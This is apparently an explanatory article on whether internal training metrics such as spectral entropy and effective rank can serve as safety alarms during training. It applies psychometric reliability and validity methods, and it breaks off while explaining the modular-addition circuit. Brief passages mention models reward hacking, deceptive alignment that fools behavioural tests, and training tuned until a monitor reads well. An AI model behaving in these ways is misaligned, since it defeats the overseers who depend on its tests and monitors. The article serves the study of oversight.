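# Validating Internal Progress Measures Before Using Them as Safety Signals During Training

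## What internal progress measures are and why they are proposed as safety signals

An internal progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's weights or internal activity during training, rather than from its answers. A good one changes gradually as a mechanism or ability forms inside the network, before the network's behaviour shows it. The idea comes from work on small networks that learn arithmetic and logic puzzles. Some AI safety researchers now hope to use such numbers on large models as safety signals, meaning values that trigger a decision about a training run, such as pausing it, testing the model more closely, or changing the data. Researchers should first have evidence that a measure tracks the property it is named after, and that evidence is hard to get.

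### What a training run records

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and changes the weights step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit those examples. The algorithm uses the gradient to determine which way to move each weight. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that the researchers kept out of training. A low training loss does not guarantee high test accuracy, because a network that has only stored the answer to every training example has a loss near zero and may still do no better than chance on new examples.

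Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and can later compute any measure on each one. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Runs with different seeds are independent repetitions of an experiment. Checkpoints from the same run closely resemble their neighbours and so are not independent, which is why *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) counts a whole run as one observation.

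Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at every training step. A weight stays large only if the training loss keeps pushing it back up, so over a long run weight decay favours solutions that need only small weights.

### Grokking on modular addition

In most training, test accuracy rises more or less together with training accuracy, but in grokking it rises long afterwards. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that were learning arithmetic with remainders, and modular addition has since become the standard task for studying it. Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number P and keeping the remainder, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

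Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set P to 113, giving 12,769 possible pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. All five seeds followed this pattern, although the length of the delay can vary widely between seeds. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a similar transformer on addition modulo 97. Every run had fitted its training data by step 250, but the step at which test accuracy reached 95% ranged from 6,500 to 21,000.

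The task suits the study of progress measures because it has so few possible inputs that researchers can test a network on every pair it has not seen, and because runs take little enough compute to repeat. Most importantly, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that their network had learned, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation, using five particular frequencies. They could then measure how much of this algorithm was already in place at earlier checkpoints by recomputing the loss after keeping only those frequencies (restricted loss) or deleting them (excluded loss).

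Training had three phases. The network memorised the training data until about epoch 1,400. The rotation circuit formed between then and epoch 9,400, while training and test loss stayed flat. Weight decay then removed what remained of the memorised solution between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and test accuracy jumped only in this last phase. For about 8,000 epochs, the network was changing internally in a way that ordinary training records did not show, and people who want an early warning hope to detect this kind of hidden change.

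The setting in which Nanda and colleagues studied grokking is unusual, however. Their network did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and weaker decay delayed grokking. Plentiful data closed the gap between training and test loss. On five-digit addition, a network trained on only 700 examples grokked, but one that saw new sums at every step did not. Language models train on vastly more data and make far fewer passes over it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

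### Where the idea of hidden progress came from

The term "progress measure" entered this literature with *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studies a different puzzle, sparse parity. The network receives a string of n random values, each +1 or −1, and must output the product of k of them without being told which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate triples. The puzzle is hard because a guess with two of the three positions right correlates with the correct answer no better than a guess with none right. For most of the networks tested, error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell rapidly.

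Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that training finds the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but they saw no success near step zero in a million training runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples were drawn, which would be odd for a random search. In their mathematical analysis, the gradient at the starting point is already slightly different for the positions that matter than for those that don't, and training amplifies this difference step after step. Progress is therefore continual, but the loss does not show it until late in training.

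This led them to propose that progress measures exist, which they defined as scalars that depend on the state of training (in practice, on the weights) and predict the time remaining until the network succeeds. Their example was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, ‖wₜ − w₀‖∞. They plotted it against time and saw gradual movement during the plateau. Since weights can move without the network learning anything, they also plotted it for a network trained on pure noise, and the result was visibly different.

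Later papers have used the term in looser and stricter ways. Nanda and colleagues ask for metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and that vary more smoothly than it does. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a progress measure of a phenomenon as a function of the weights and the training step for which some rule turns its value into 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 when it does not. Taken literally, this definition is much weaker. Test accuracy itself would qualify, because it shows whether the network has generalised and the definition does not require a measure to change early. Gu and colleagues fairly criticise researchers for rarely explaining why a measure that tracks grokking should track it.

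For safety, the relevant meaning of "progress measure" is closer to that of Barez and colleagues, who describe a scalar computed from a model's internals that varies continuously while a mechanism forms and can therefore track the mechanism before behaviour changes. They also note that researchers usually derive such a measure by analysing the finished mechanism, then apply it retrospectively to earlier checkpoints. This seriously limits its use as a warning. Nanda and colleagues, for example, knew which five frequencies to track because they already had the trained network.

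### Spectral entropy and effective rank

A measure that needs no prior knowledge of the mechanism would avoid this problem, and Nanda and colleagues named such task-independent measures as one possible way to scale to larger models. Several candidates are computed from the spectrum of a matrix, meaning its singular values or eigenvalues. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Researchers also use the eigenvalues of covariance matrices, which describe how a network's activations (the values its internal units take on a set of inputs) vary together. Each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along one direction. Both kinds of spectrum show whether many directions contribute or a few dominate.

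Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a signal-processing paper of 2007, turned this into a single number. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to one:

pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_d)

Treat these shares as probabilities and take their entropy, which is the spectral entropy. Its exponential is the effective rank:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_d log p_d)

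effective rank = exp(H)

Many authors also divide H by log d, its largest possible value, to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

Suppose a covariance matrix has four directions with normalised eigenvalues 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The large one contributes −0.7 × log 0.7 ≈ 0.25 to the entropy and each small one contributes about 0.23, so H ≈ 0.94. Dividing by log 4 ≈ 1.39 gives a normalised entropy of about 0.68, and exp(0.94) gives an effective rank of about 2.6. The ordinary rank is 4, but the matrix is as concentrated as one that uses 2.6 directions equally. Four equal eigenvalues would give an effective rank of 4, and a single non-zero one would give 1. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change the effective rank.

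The formula can be applied to any matrix, which causes a great deal of confusion. Mehendale and Chopra apply it to weight matrices. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the covariance of activations in the network's penultimate layer. *Spectral Lens* (2026) pairs the effective rank of activations in language models with the spectra of gradients computed separately for each text sequence, and reports that the result depends on which weight matrix one picks.

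Researchers use "spectral entropy" for two different quantities, one computed from a network's weights and the other from its activations. The spectrum of a weight matrix depends only on the weights, but the spectrum of activations also depends on the inputs the researcher feeds in, so two teams with the same network and different inputs can get different values. Truong and colleagues point out that other work uses the term for weights, and warn that the two measures are not interchangeable, because a network can reorganise its activations without a matching change in its weight spectra.

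Even with the object fixed, the effective rank also depends on whether it is computed from singular values or covariance eigenvalues. For centred data (data with the average subtracted), the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Taking the square roots of the four eigenvalues above and normalising again raises the effective rank from 2.6 to about 3.6. The gap can be much larger on real models. Wang computed both versions on a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 directions per layer, as released by its developers. Singular values gave about 120, while covariance eigenvalues gave 1.06, because one direction carried 99.5% of the variance. A reader who saw only the second figure might well conclude that the layer had collapsed, when nothing was wrong with it.

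### The case for monitoring during training

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, makes the most ambitious version of the safety argument. Developmental interpretability studies how mechanisms form during training, whereas most interpretability work examines the finished model. Kendiukhov compares examining a finished model to an autopsy, because it can find the cause of a problem only after the fact. The review proposes instead to "monitor the training process for the precursors to unsafe cognition" and to intervene before the undesirable mechanism has formed. On this view, the main work of safety should shift from auditing trained models to governing training.

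There are decent reasons to want internal safety signals during training. Some abilities appear abruptly, and behavioural tests can't detect them beforehand. Nanda and colleagues cite the finding that a model with as little as 30% more parameters can suddenly start reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. Behaviour may also be misleading. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety methods are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. Repairs after training may be shallow too, since techniques that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can suppress the behaviour while leaving the knowledge in place.

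Some evidence from language models also suggests that internal changes can precede changes in behavior. Barez and colleagues describe one study in which attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before the model improved on a grammar benchmark, and another in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before rapid gains. In the loop they sketch, a safety team would monitor a chosen quantity at checkpoints, decide in advance what range is acceptable and how to respond to a breach, intervene if one occurs, and then re-evaluate the model. According to their survey, no published system does all of this at scale. Nearly all the early-warning evidence is also retrospective, because researchers knew when the change had happened before they looked for its precursor.

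### From a number to a decision

Suppose a team pauses an expensive run because the spectral entropy of some layer has dropped. The pause makes sense only if a chain of three claims holds:

- the number reflects an internal property, for instance that a particular circuit is forming;
- that property foretells the behaviour the team is worried about;
- the forecast is accurate enough, and early enough, to act on.

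Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and published results include failures of each.

Psychologists have long had to ask whether an intelligence test measures intelligence, and psychometrics, the science of such tests, has standard ways of checking. Progress measures can also fail badly to reflect the property they are meant to measure. Many practitioners read effective rank as a sign of health, and a fall in it as damage. Wang trained a language model repeatedly on the same eight examples, which made its loss on unseen text 75% worse than that of a healthy run. The effective rank of its activations rose to 329, compared with 175 for the healthy run, so using a fall in effective rank as the warning sign would have led to rating the damaged model as the better one.

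A measure can also track a property accurately when that property doesn't predict what happens next. Mehendale and Chopra used effective rank to follow the compression of weight matrices during grokking, and there is no reason to doubt that the matrices were compressing. But the steepest fall came about 900 steps after test accuracy had reached 95%, too late to serve as a warning. Truong and colleagues found that the entropy of activations falls before their transformers generalise, but they saw the same fall in a simpler type of network that never generalised.

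Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, though smooth, could not have predicted when the jump would come. A signal must also outperform those that take less computation. Wang built an alarm from several spectral measures and tested it on three kinds of damage, with three seeds each. It went off in all nine cases, but in only one did it go off before an alarm based on held-out text loss, by ten training steps.

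False alarms matter too, particularly if the danger is rare. Suppose ten of a thousand training runs develop a dangerous mechanism, and a signal catches nine of them but also goes off in 5% of the harmless runs. Only nine of its roughly 59 alarms will be real. Telling a 5% false-alarm rate from a 20% one requires watching many healthy runs from start to finish. Wang set the thresholds using two healthy seeds, which were not enough to prevent false alarms on a third.

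## How psychometrics tests a measure

A psychological test produces a number for something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Psychometricians examine the number's reliability (how free it is of measurement error) and its validity (whether it supports the interpretation people give it). High reliability does not guarantee validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It returns its maximum reading every time, but that reading shows almost nothing about how hot the water is.

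Most of these checks carry over to training runs, with networks in the place of people.

### Measurement error and reliability

Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that the instrument would give over endless repetitions under equivalent conditions. "True" is a slightly misleading word for it, because T includes any consistent bias. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has no error in this sense. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

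reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Suppose a team trains 40 networks and computes the effective rank of one layer in each, at the same training step, using a probe set of 50 inputs (the examples fed in to compute the measure). The 40 values have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from which inputs the team happened to pick, so reliability is 0.6. The team cannot observe T, the true value for each network, but it can estimate reliability by drawing a second probe set of 50 inputs, measuring all the networks again and correlating the two sets of values. Reliability depends on the networks as well as the measure. If all 40 were nearly identical, their true differences would be tiny and the same amount of error would account for most of the variance.

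Averaging several measurements leaves T alone and shrinks the error. With n equivalent measurements the error variance falls to var(E)/n, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average, where ρ is the reliability of a single measurement:

ρₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If one probe set gives a reliability of 0.6, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.75 for the average over two sets, 0.86 for four and 0.90 for six. The formula applies to averages of separate values, not to a single effective rank computed from 300 pooled inputs. Pooling also changes the true score, because the effective rank of 50 activation vectors cannot exceed 50, while that of 300 can.

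Unreliability also hides real relationships. As Lin explains, a measure's correlation with a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at about 0.63. Error in the criterion lowers it further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure × reliability of criterion)

Test accuracy is a common criterion for progress measures, and it can be noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the accuracy of nine models on mathematics tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points when only the random seed of the evaluation changed. One of those tests has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about three points. Noise in a measure or its criterion lowers the observed correlation between them. If the measure has a reliability of 0.6 and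 the criterion 0.7, even a perfect relationship between the underlying properties will produce a correlation of only about 0.65.

A measure needs to be more reliable when more important decisions depend on it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement between raters who score AI agents: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. These figures are conventions, and they concern only agreement between raters. Still, a measure that can stop an expensive training run surely belongs in the strictest group.

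### Several sources of error at once

Classical test theory puts all measurement error into one term. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates the error by source, so that researchers can find out which source to spend money on reducing.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method on simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of learner writing, using four wordings of the instructions and five repeat runs of each combination. Repeat runs of a single combination agree very well, at about 0.93, but this only shows that the same model with the same instructions gives roughly the same grade again. When differences between models and wordings count as error, the reliability of a single grade drops to 0.74. Five repeat runs raise it to 0.78, whereas four grades spread over two models and two wordings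 raise it to 0.88.

For progress measures, the main sources of error are the seed, the probe set and the checkpoint. Suppose a team wants to compare training recipes, for instance different strengths of weight decay, and finds that the variation in its measure breaks down as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between recipes | 50 |
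| Differences between seeds within a recipe | 30 |
| Different probe sets rank the recipes differently | 10 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints rank the recipes differently | 4 |
| Everything else | 6 |

If the team averages over s seeds, p probe sets and c checkpoints, the reliability of its comparison is

50 / (50 + 30/s + 10/p + 4/c + 6/(s × p × c))

One seed and one probe set give 0.50. Using ten probe sets, still with one run per recipe, raises this only to 0.58, because extra probe sets don't average out the variation between seeds. Five seeds with one probe set give 0.70.

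A team monitoring a single run, by contrast, wants to know whether that run is in trouble, whatever the recipe usually does, so differences between seeds are part of what it is trying to detect. Variance between seeds now counts as signal instead of error, and the reliability of one measurement becomes (50 + 30)/100 = 0.80. The same measure can therefore be good enough for monitoring runs but too noisy for comparing recipes, so readers learn little from a reliability figure unless they know which comparison it is for.

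The checkpoint counts as a source of error only over a short stretch of training in which the property should hardly change, because a progress measure is meant to detect change over longer stretches.

When an alarm uses a fixed threshold, the reliability estimate must also count shifts that affect every run equally. A probe set that raises every run's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but it can push healthy runs past the threshold. In Kishore's example, counting such shifts as error lowers the reliability of a single grade from 0.74 to 0.67. A monitoring team can avoid this source of error by always using the same probe set.

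Kishore also built a bias towards longer answers into the simulated grades. The reliability analysis did not reveal it, because reliability analysis cannot find a bias that all the measurements share. A comparison with simulated human graders did not reveal it either, since the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested directly for an effect of length.

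### What it means for a measure to be valid

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of this harder problem. In its example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating needs to report only that correlation and a description of the study. If the psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat more over exams. Deciding between these explanations requires further evidence, such as whether the test also predicts reactions to electric shocks and whether it is unrelated to career goals.

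A researcher takes the same step in going from "this number fell before test accuracy rose" to "this number shows a generalising circuit forming". *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the unsupported version of this step "measurement by renaming". Its examples come from social science, where researchers compute a distance between two texts' numerical representations and then call it novelty or creativity. Describing a fall in spectral entropy as the network organising its knowledge would be similar.

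Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things, which they call a nomological network. For example, a theory of the rotation circuit in modular addition predicts that the circuit forms before test accuracy rises, that deleting it damages answers to unseen sums, and that it never forms in a network trained on random answers. A measure of the circuit should match all three predictions. If one fails, the measure or the theory may be wrong, and the failed prediction alone does not show which.

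A criterion may also turn out to be worse than the measure it was supposed to check. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of heat, but later trusted them over touch because their readings fitted better with everything else people knew, including the constant melting points of substances. Test accuracy plays a similar role to touch in work on grokking. It stayed low for thousands of epochs while the modular addition circuit was forming, so a measure that disagreed with it during that period was not necessarily wrong. But a researcher would need comparable support for a progress measure before using this argument to excuse a disagreement.

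Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* brought these ideas together. Messick treats validity as a property of the interpretations and actions that people base on a score, rather than of the test itself. He describes two ways for a score to go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as when a measure of "dangerous capability" responds to only one of several mechanisms that could produce the capability. It can also pick up something irrelevant, as when effective rank varies with the length of the input texts.

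Messick also counts the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, but distinguishes harm caused by a defect in the measurement from harm that follows from an accurate one. If an alarm keeps stopping harmless runs of one architecture because that architecture has narrower layers, the measurement is defective. If it correctly stops a dangerous run and the company loses money, the measurement was fine and the loss is a policy question. Consequences also include how people respond to the score. For example, they may adjust training until the number looks good, and a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure (Goodhart's law).

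*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a narrower definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. This definition leaves out consequences, so it is less useful for deciding whether to act on an alarm. But it makes clear what it should mean to claim that a number measures a circuit, and researchers can test that claim by changing the circuit and seeing whether the number changes.

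### Kinds of evidence

Criterion evidence comes from comparing the measure with an independent observation of the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl separate predictive studies, where the criterion is observed later, from concurrent ones, where the measure and the criterion are observed at about the same time. A safety signal needs predictive evidence that it gives enough lead time to act. Researchers should also fix the threshold before they look at the outcomes, since almost any fluctuating curve has some feature just before the event that they could mistake for a warning in hindsight.

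Known-groups evidence comes from testing a measure on cases where the answer is already clear. The creators of a scale of attitudes to the church, for example, checked that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Li and colleagues recommend assembling clear high cases, clear low cases and borderline ones before any statistical work. For training runs, the low group could include untrained networks and networks trained on random labels, which can memorise but have nothing general to learn. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* included an informal known-groups test, a comparison with a network trained on pure noise. Activation entropy failed another such test because it fell in a simple network that never generalised.

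A measure can also separate groups too well. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence test item correlating 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would hardly measure anything except age. Training step is the equivalent of age for a model, so a progress measure that correlates 0.95 with it may measure little except how long the model has trained.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. If a weight-based measure and an ablation experiment (removing parts of the network and observing the damage) both indicate that a circuit has formed, their agreement is unlikely to come from a shared flaw. Agreement between two spectral measures of the same matrix is weaker evidence, because both are computed from the same spectrum.

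Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not track things it is not meant to measure. Some measures of language model capability seem to fail this test. Researchers have applied factor analysis to benchmark scores to extract general capabilities, as psychologists extract factors of intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that the dominant factor appears to be largely a proxy for the number of parameters.

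Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction beyond simpler ones. Suppose that, across many runs, a spectral measure at step 2,000 correlates 0.60 with how early the network will generalise. The total size of the weights correlates 0.70 with the same outcome and 0.80 with the spectral measure. Weight size alone accounts for 49.0% of the variation in the outcome (0.70 squared), and adding the spectral measure raises this to only 49.4%. The correlation of 0.60 is real, but almost all of it reflects information already available from weight size. Readers cannot detect this if a paper reports only the 0.60.

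### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, combine convergent and discriminant evidence in one table. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. Two tests may correlate because they measure the same trait or because they share a method, and researchers can't tell which if they study only one trait or use only one method. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure several traits by several methods and correlate each measure with all the others.

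Take two constructs from modular addition, the strength of the generalising circuit and the strength of the memorised solution. A team estimates each from the weights alone and again by ablation, at the same step in 60 independent runs. In the invented results below, the numbers in brackets are reliabilities. This measure set passes:

| | Circuit, weights | Memory, weights | Circuit, ablation | Memory, ablation |
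|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, weights | (0.90) | | | |
| Memory, weights | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Circuit, ablation | **0.70** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Memory, ablation | 0.20 | **0.65** | 0.35 | (0.86) |

The bold entries are correlations between different methods of measuring the same construct. They should be clearly above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method (0.15 and 0.20) and those between different constructs measured by the same method (0.30 and 0.35). The bold entries meet all three conditions. Campbell and Fiske add that the constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern across methods, but checking this takes at least three constructs.

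The next set fails:

| | Circuit, weights | Memory, weights | Circuit, ablation | Memory, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, weights | (0.90) | | | |
| Memory, weights | 0.80 | (0.88) | | |
| Circuit, ablation | **0.35** | 0.33 | (0.85) | |
| Memory, ablation | 0.34 | **0.32** | 0.75 | (0.86) |

The two circuit measures still correlate at 0.35, which is statistically significant with 60 runs, but a paper that reported only this number as evidence of convergent validity would be misleading. In the rest of the table, the weight-based circuit measure correlates at 0.80 with the weight-based memory measure, and it correlates about as well with the ablation-based memory measure as with the ablation-based circuit measure. Both weight-based measures probably reflect mostly something general, such as how large the weights are.

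Real matrices often look like the second one. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats in two ways, with an activity wheel and with an obstacle the rats had to cross. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on retesting. Hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger at the obstacle. Presumably, the wheel mainly measured how much each rat ran.

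The method requires many independent cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a new questionnaire for language models with a standard human personality test. The largest correlation was 0.53, and with only 25 models, none of the 25 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Experiments on progress measures often have three to five seeds per condition. With five runs, an observed correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.97.

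### Why checkpoints cannot stand in for runs

Saving 200 checkpoints from one run does not solve this shortage, because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Correlating the measure with test accuracy across all 200 would treat them as if they were. Lin describes the same mistake in psychological studies that treat 1,000 answers from one language model as 1,000 independent participants.

Correlation between successive checkpoints can greatly reduce the information in a comparison of two curves. Suppose both curves fluctuate around steady levels, and each value correlates 0.95 with the one before it in the same curve. If the curves are unrelated, their correlation over n checkpoints is about as uncertain as one calculated from n(1 − 0.95²)/(1 + 0.95²) independent observations. For 200 checkpoints, that is about ten independent observations.

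Curves with a trend correlate whether or not they are related. The statistician Udny Yule showed this in 1926 with the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England and the death rate in England and Wales. Both declined between 1866 and 1911, and *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) gives their correlation as 0.95. A correlation coefficient measures whether two series are above their averages at the same times, and any two falling series are above average early and below average late.

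*Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level*, a study of language change, simulated 10,000 random series with an upward drift and correlated each with the global sea level. More than half of the correlations exceeded 0.75. When the study correlated year-to-year changes instead of levels, the average correlation was zero.

Two unrelated series can be correlated even if neither has a trend. A random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step, tends to wander away from its average and stay away for a long time. Two independent walks therefore spend long periods on the same side of their averages, or on opposite sides, by chance. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes simulations of 1,000 pairs of walks with no drift, in which a more general measure of association was also substantial.

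During training, loss usually falls, weight norms drift and spectra change shape, so almost any internal number will correlate with almost any measure of performance. Correlating changes between checkpoints removes much of this problem, but it amplifies measurement noise and misses delayed relationships.

Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty with brain recordings that drift during an experiment. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* shows that a standard analysis can mistake randomly drifting signals for neurons that track the value of an action, because it treats successive trials as independent. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* handles this problem by generating artificial sessions, with stimulus sequences the animal never saw, and testing whether the recorded activity fits the real session better than the artificial ones.

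Researchers could apply a similar test to training runs by pairing the measure from one run with the test accuracy of another. If the measure from run A predicts the jump in run B as well as the jump in run A, it adds little information beyond the typical course of training. Grokking experiments suit this test because the jump comes at very different steps in different seeds. The number of runs still limits the conclusion. Three runs allow six ways of pairing measures with outcomes, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. With five runs there are 120 ways, so the probability falls to one in 120. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which compares language models at different stages of training, correctly counts three training seeds as three repetitions, however many points it samples from each.

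Studies within one run and studies across runs can also give different answers that are both correct. Experienced typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people does not by itself support causal conclusions about processes inside one person. Likewise, runs with a low effective rank at step 5,000 might generalise sooner than others, even if a fall in effective rank during a run does not predict generalisation in that run. An alarm that responds to changes within a run therefore needs to be tested on such changes in many runs.

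### Alarms for rare events

Signal detection theory describes a detector by two rates. The hit rate is the share of dangerous runs that set it off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that do. To calculate how often an alarm is correct, one also needs the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are dangerous.

The earlier example, in which only nine of about 59 alarms were real, had a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Odds give the same result more quickly. Before any alarm, the odds that a run is dangerous are 1 to 99. An alarm is 18 times as likely in a dangerous run as in a harmless one (90% divided by 5%), so after an alarm the odds are 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%.

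Whether 15% is high enough to act on depends on the response. It easily justifies an afternoon of extra tests, but it is a poor reason to discard a training run that cost millions. If there is no alarm, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

A team can make alarms more trustworthy by setting a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more dangerous runs. Signal detection theory separates the choice of threshold from the detector's underlying ability to tell the two groups apart, which it expresses as

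d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Rates of 90% and 5% give d′ = 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.9. If the measure follows normal curves of equal width in both groups, the team could tighten the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless runs set off the alarm. About 81% of alarms would then be real, but the team would detect only 43% of dangerous runs.

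A second detector with the same rates would raise the probability after two alarms to about 77% if the two detectors' errors were independent. Errors are probably not independent when two measures share a method, and a multitrait-multimethod matrix would show this.

The false-alarm rate must be measured per run. A monitor that checks 100 checkpoints has 100 chances to go off, so a 5% rate at each checkpoint can mean false alarms in a large share of healthy runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of healthy runs set off the alarm, a team would have to watch 59 healthy runs without a single false alarm. If the detector still caught 90% of dangerous runs, half of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, and establishing a rate that low would take about 330 healthy runs without a false alarm.

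### Whether networks have stable properties to measure

Psychologists developed these methods for people, whose traits change slowly, and networks may have no such stable traits. Lin argues that the standards of human psychometrics assume a target with some inherent stability, and that language models are both too rigid under fixed conditions and too sensitive to irrelevant changes. In one study that Lin cites, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that models had seemed to hold. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological property. Under the causal definition of validity, a test of an attribute that doesn't exist can't be valid, however reliable its scores.

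Even a real property may need a different measure in each system. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for applying psychometrics to AI, points out that a prompt designed to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. With progress measures, the network also changes during the study, so a fall in effective rank might reflect a forming circuit early in training but only shrinking weights later.

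The objection is strong against giving personality questionnaires to chatbots but weaker against measures of mechanisms. Cronbach and Meehl did not require scores to be stable. They wrote that whether stability counts for or against a measure depends on the theory of the construct. A mood scale that never changed would be a bad one, and so would a progress measure that stayed constant while a circuit formed. Under the theory, the progress measure only has to agree across probe sets and across neighbouring checkpoints, where the mechanism should be the same.

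Researchers can also experiment on networks in ways that psychologists cannot experiment on people. Cronbach and Meehl mention a psychologist who defended a maze test as a measure of planning because patients did worse on it after brain surgery, while their scores on ordinary verbal tests did not fall. Researchers routinely remove one component of a network and leave the rest intact, and they can restore the original from a checkpoint and try again. This makes it much more practical to test whether an attribute exists and causes the score in a network than in a person.

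Lin recommends defining constructs in computational terms instead of assuming that human ones apply. The rotation circuit in modular addition meets this standard, since researchers know what it computes and can delete it. Before validating a measure of deceptiveness, which does not yet meet the standard, researchers would have to show that a common internal property underlies the various behaviours called deceptive, and that it remains the same property as training continues.

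## Losses derived from a known circuit: restricted and excluded loss

Restricted loss and excluded loss are unusually closely tied to a mechanism that researchers understand. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network added numbers, then used this to define both losses, which can be computed at any checkpoint.

### How the network adds

The network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and 112 and gives each of the 113 possible answers c a score, called a logit. The highest score decides its answer. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network computes its scores in three steps:

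1. The embedding, a table that turns each input into a list of numbers, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does the same for b.
2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine them using the identity cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)) and the matching one for sines. This adds the two angles.
3. The output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every c. A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

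The circuit doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder, because adding 113 to a + b moves the point around the circle exactly k times, back to where it started.

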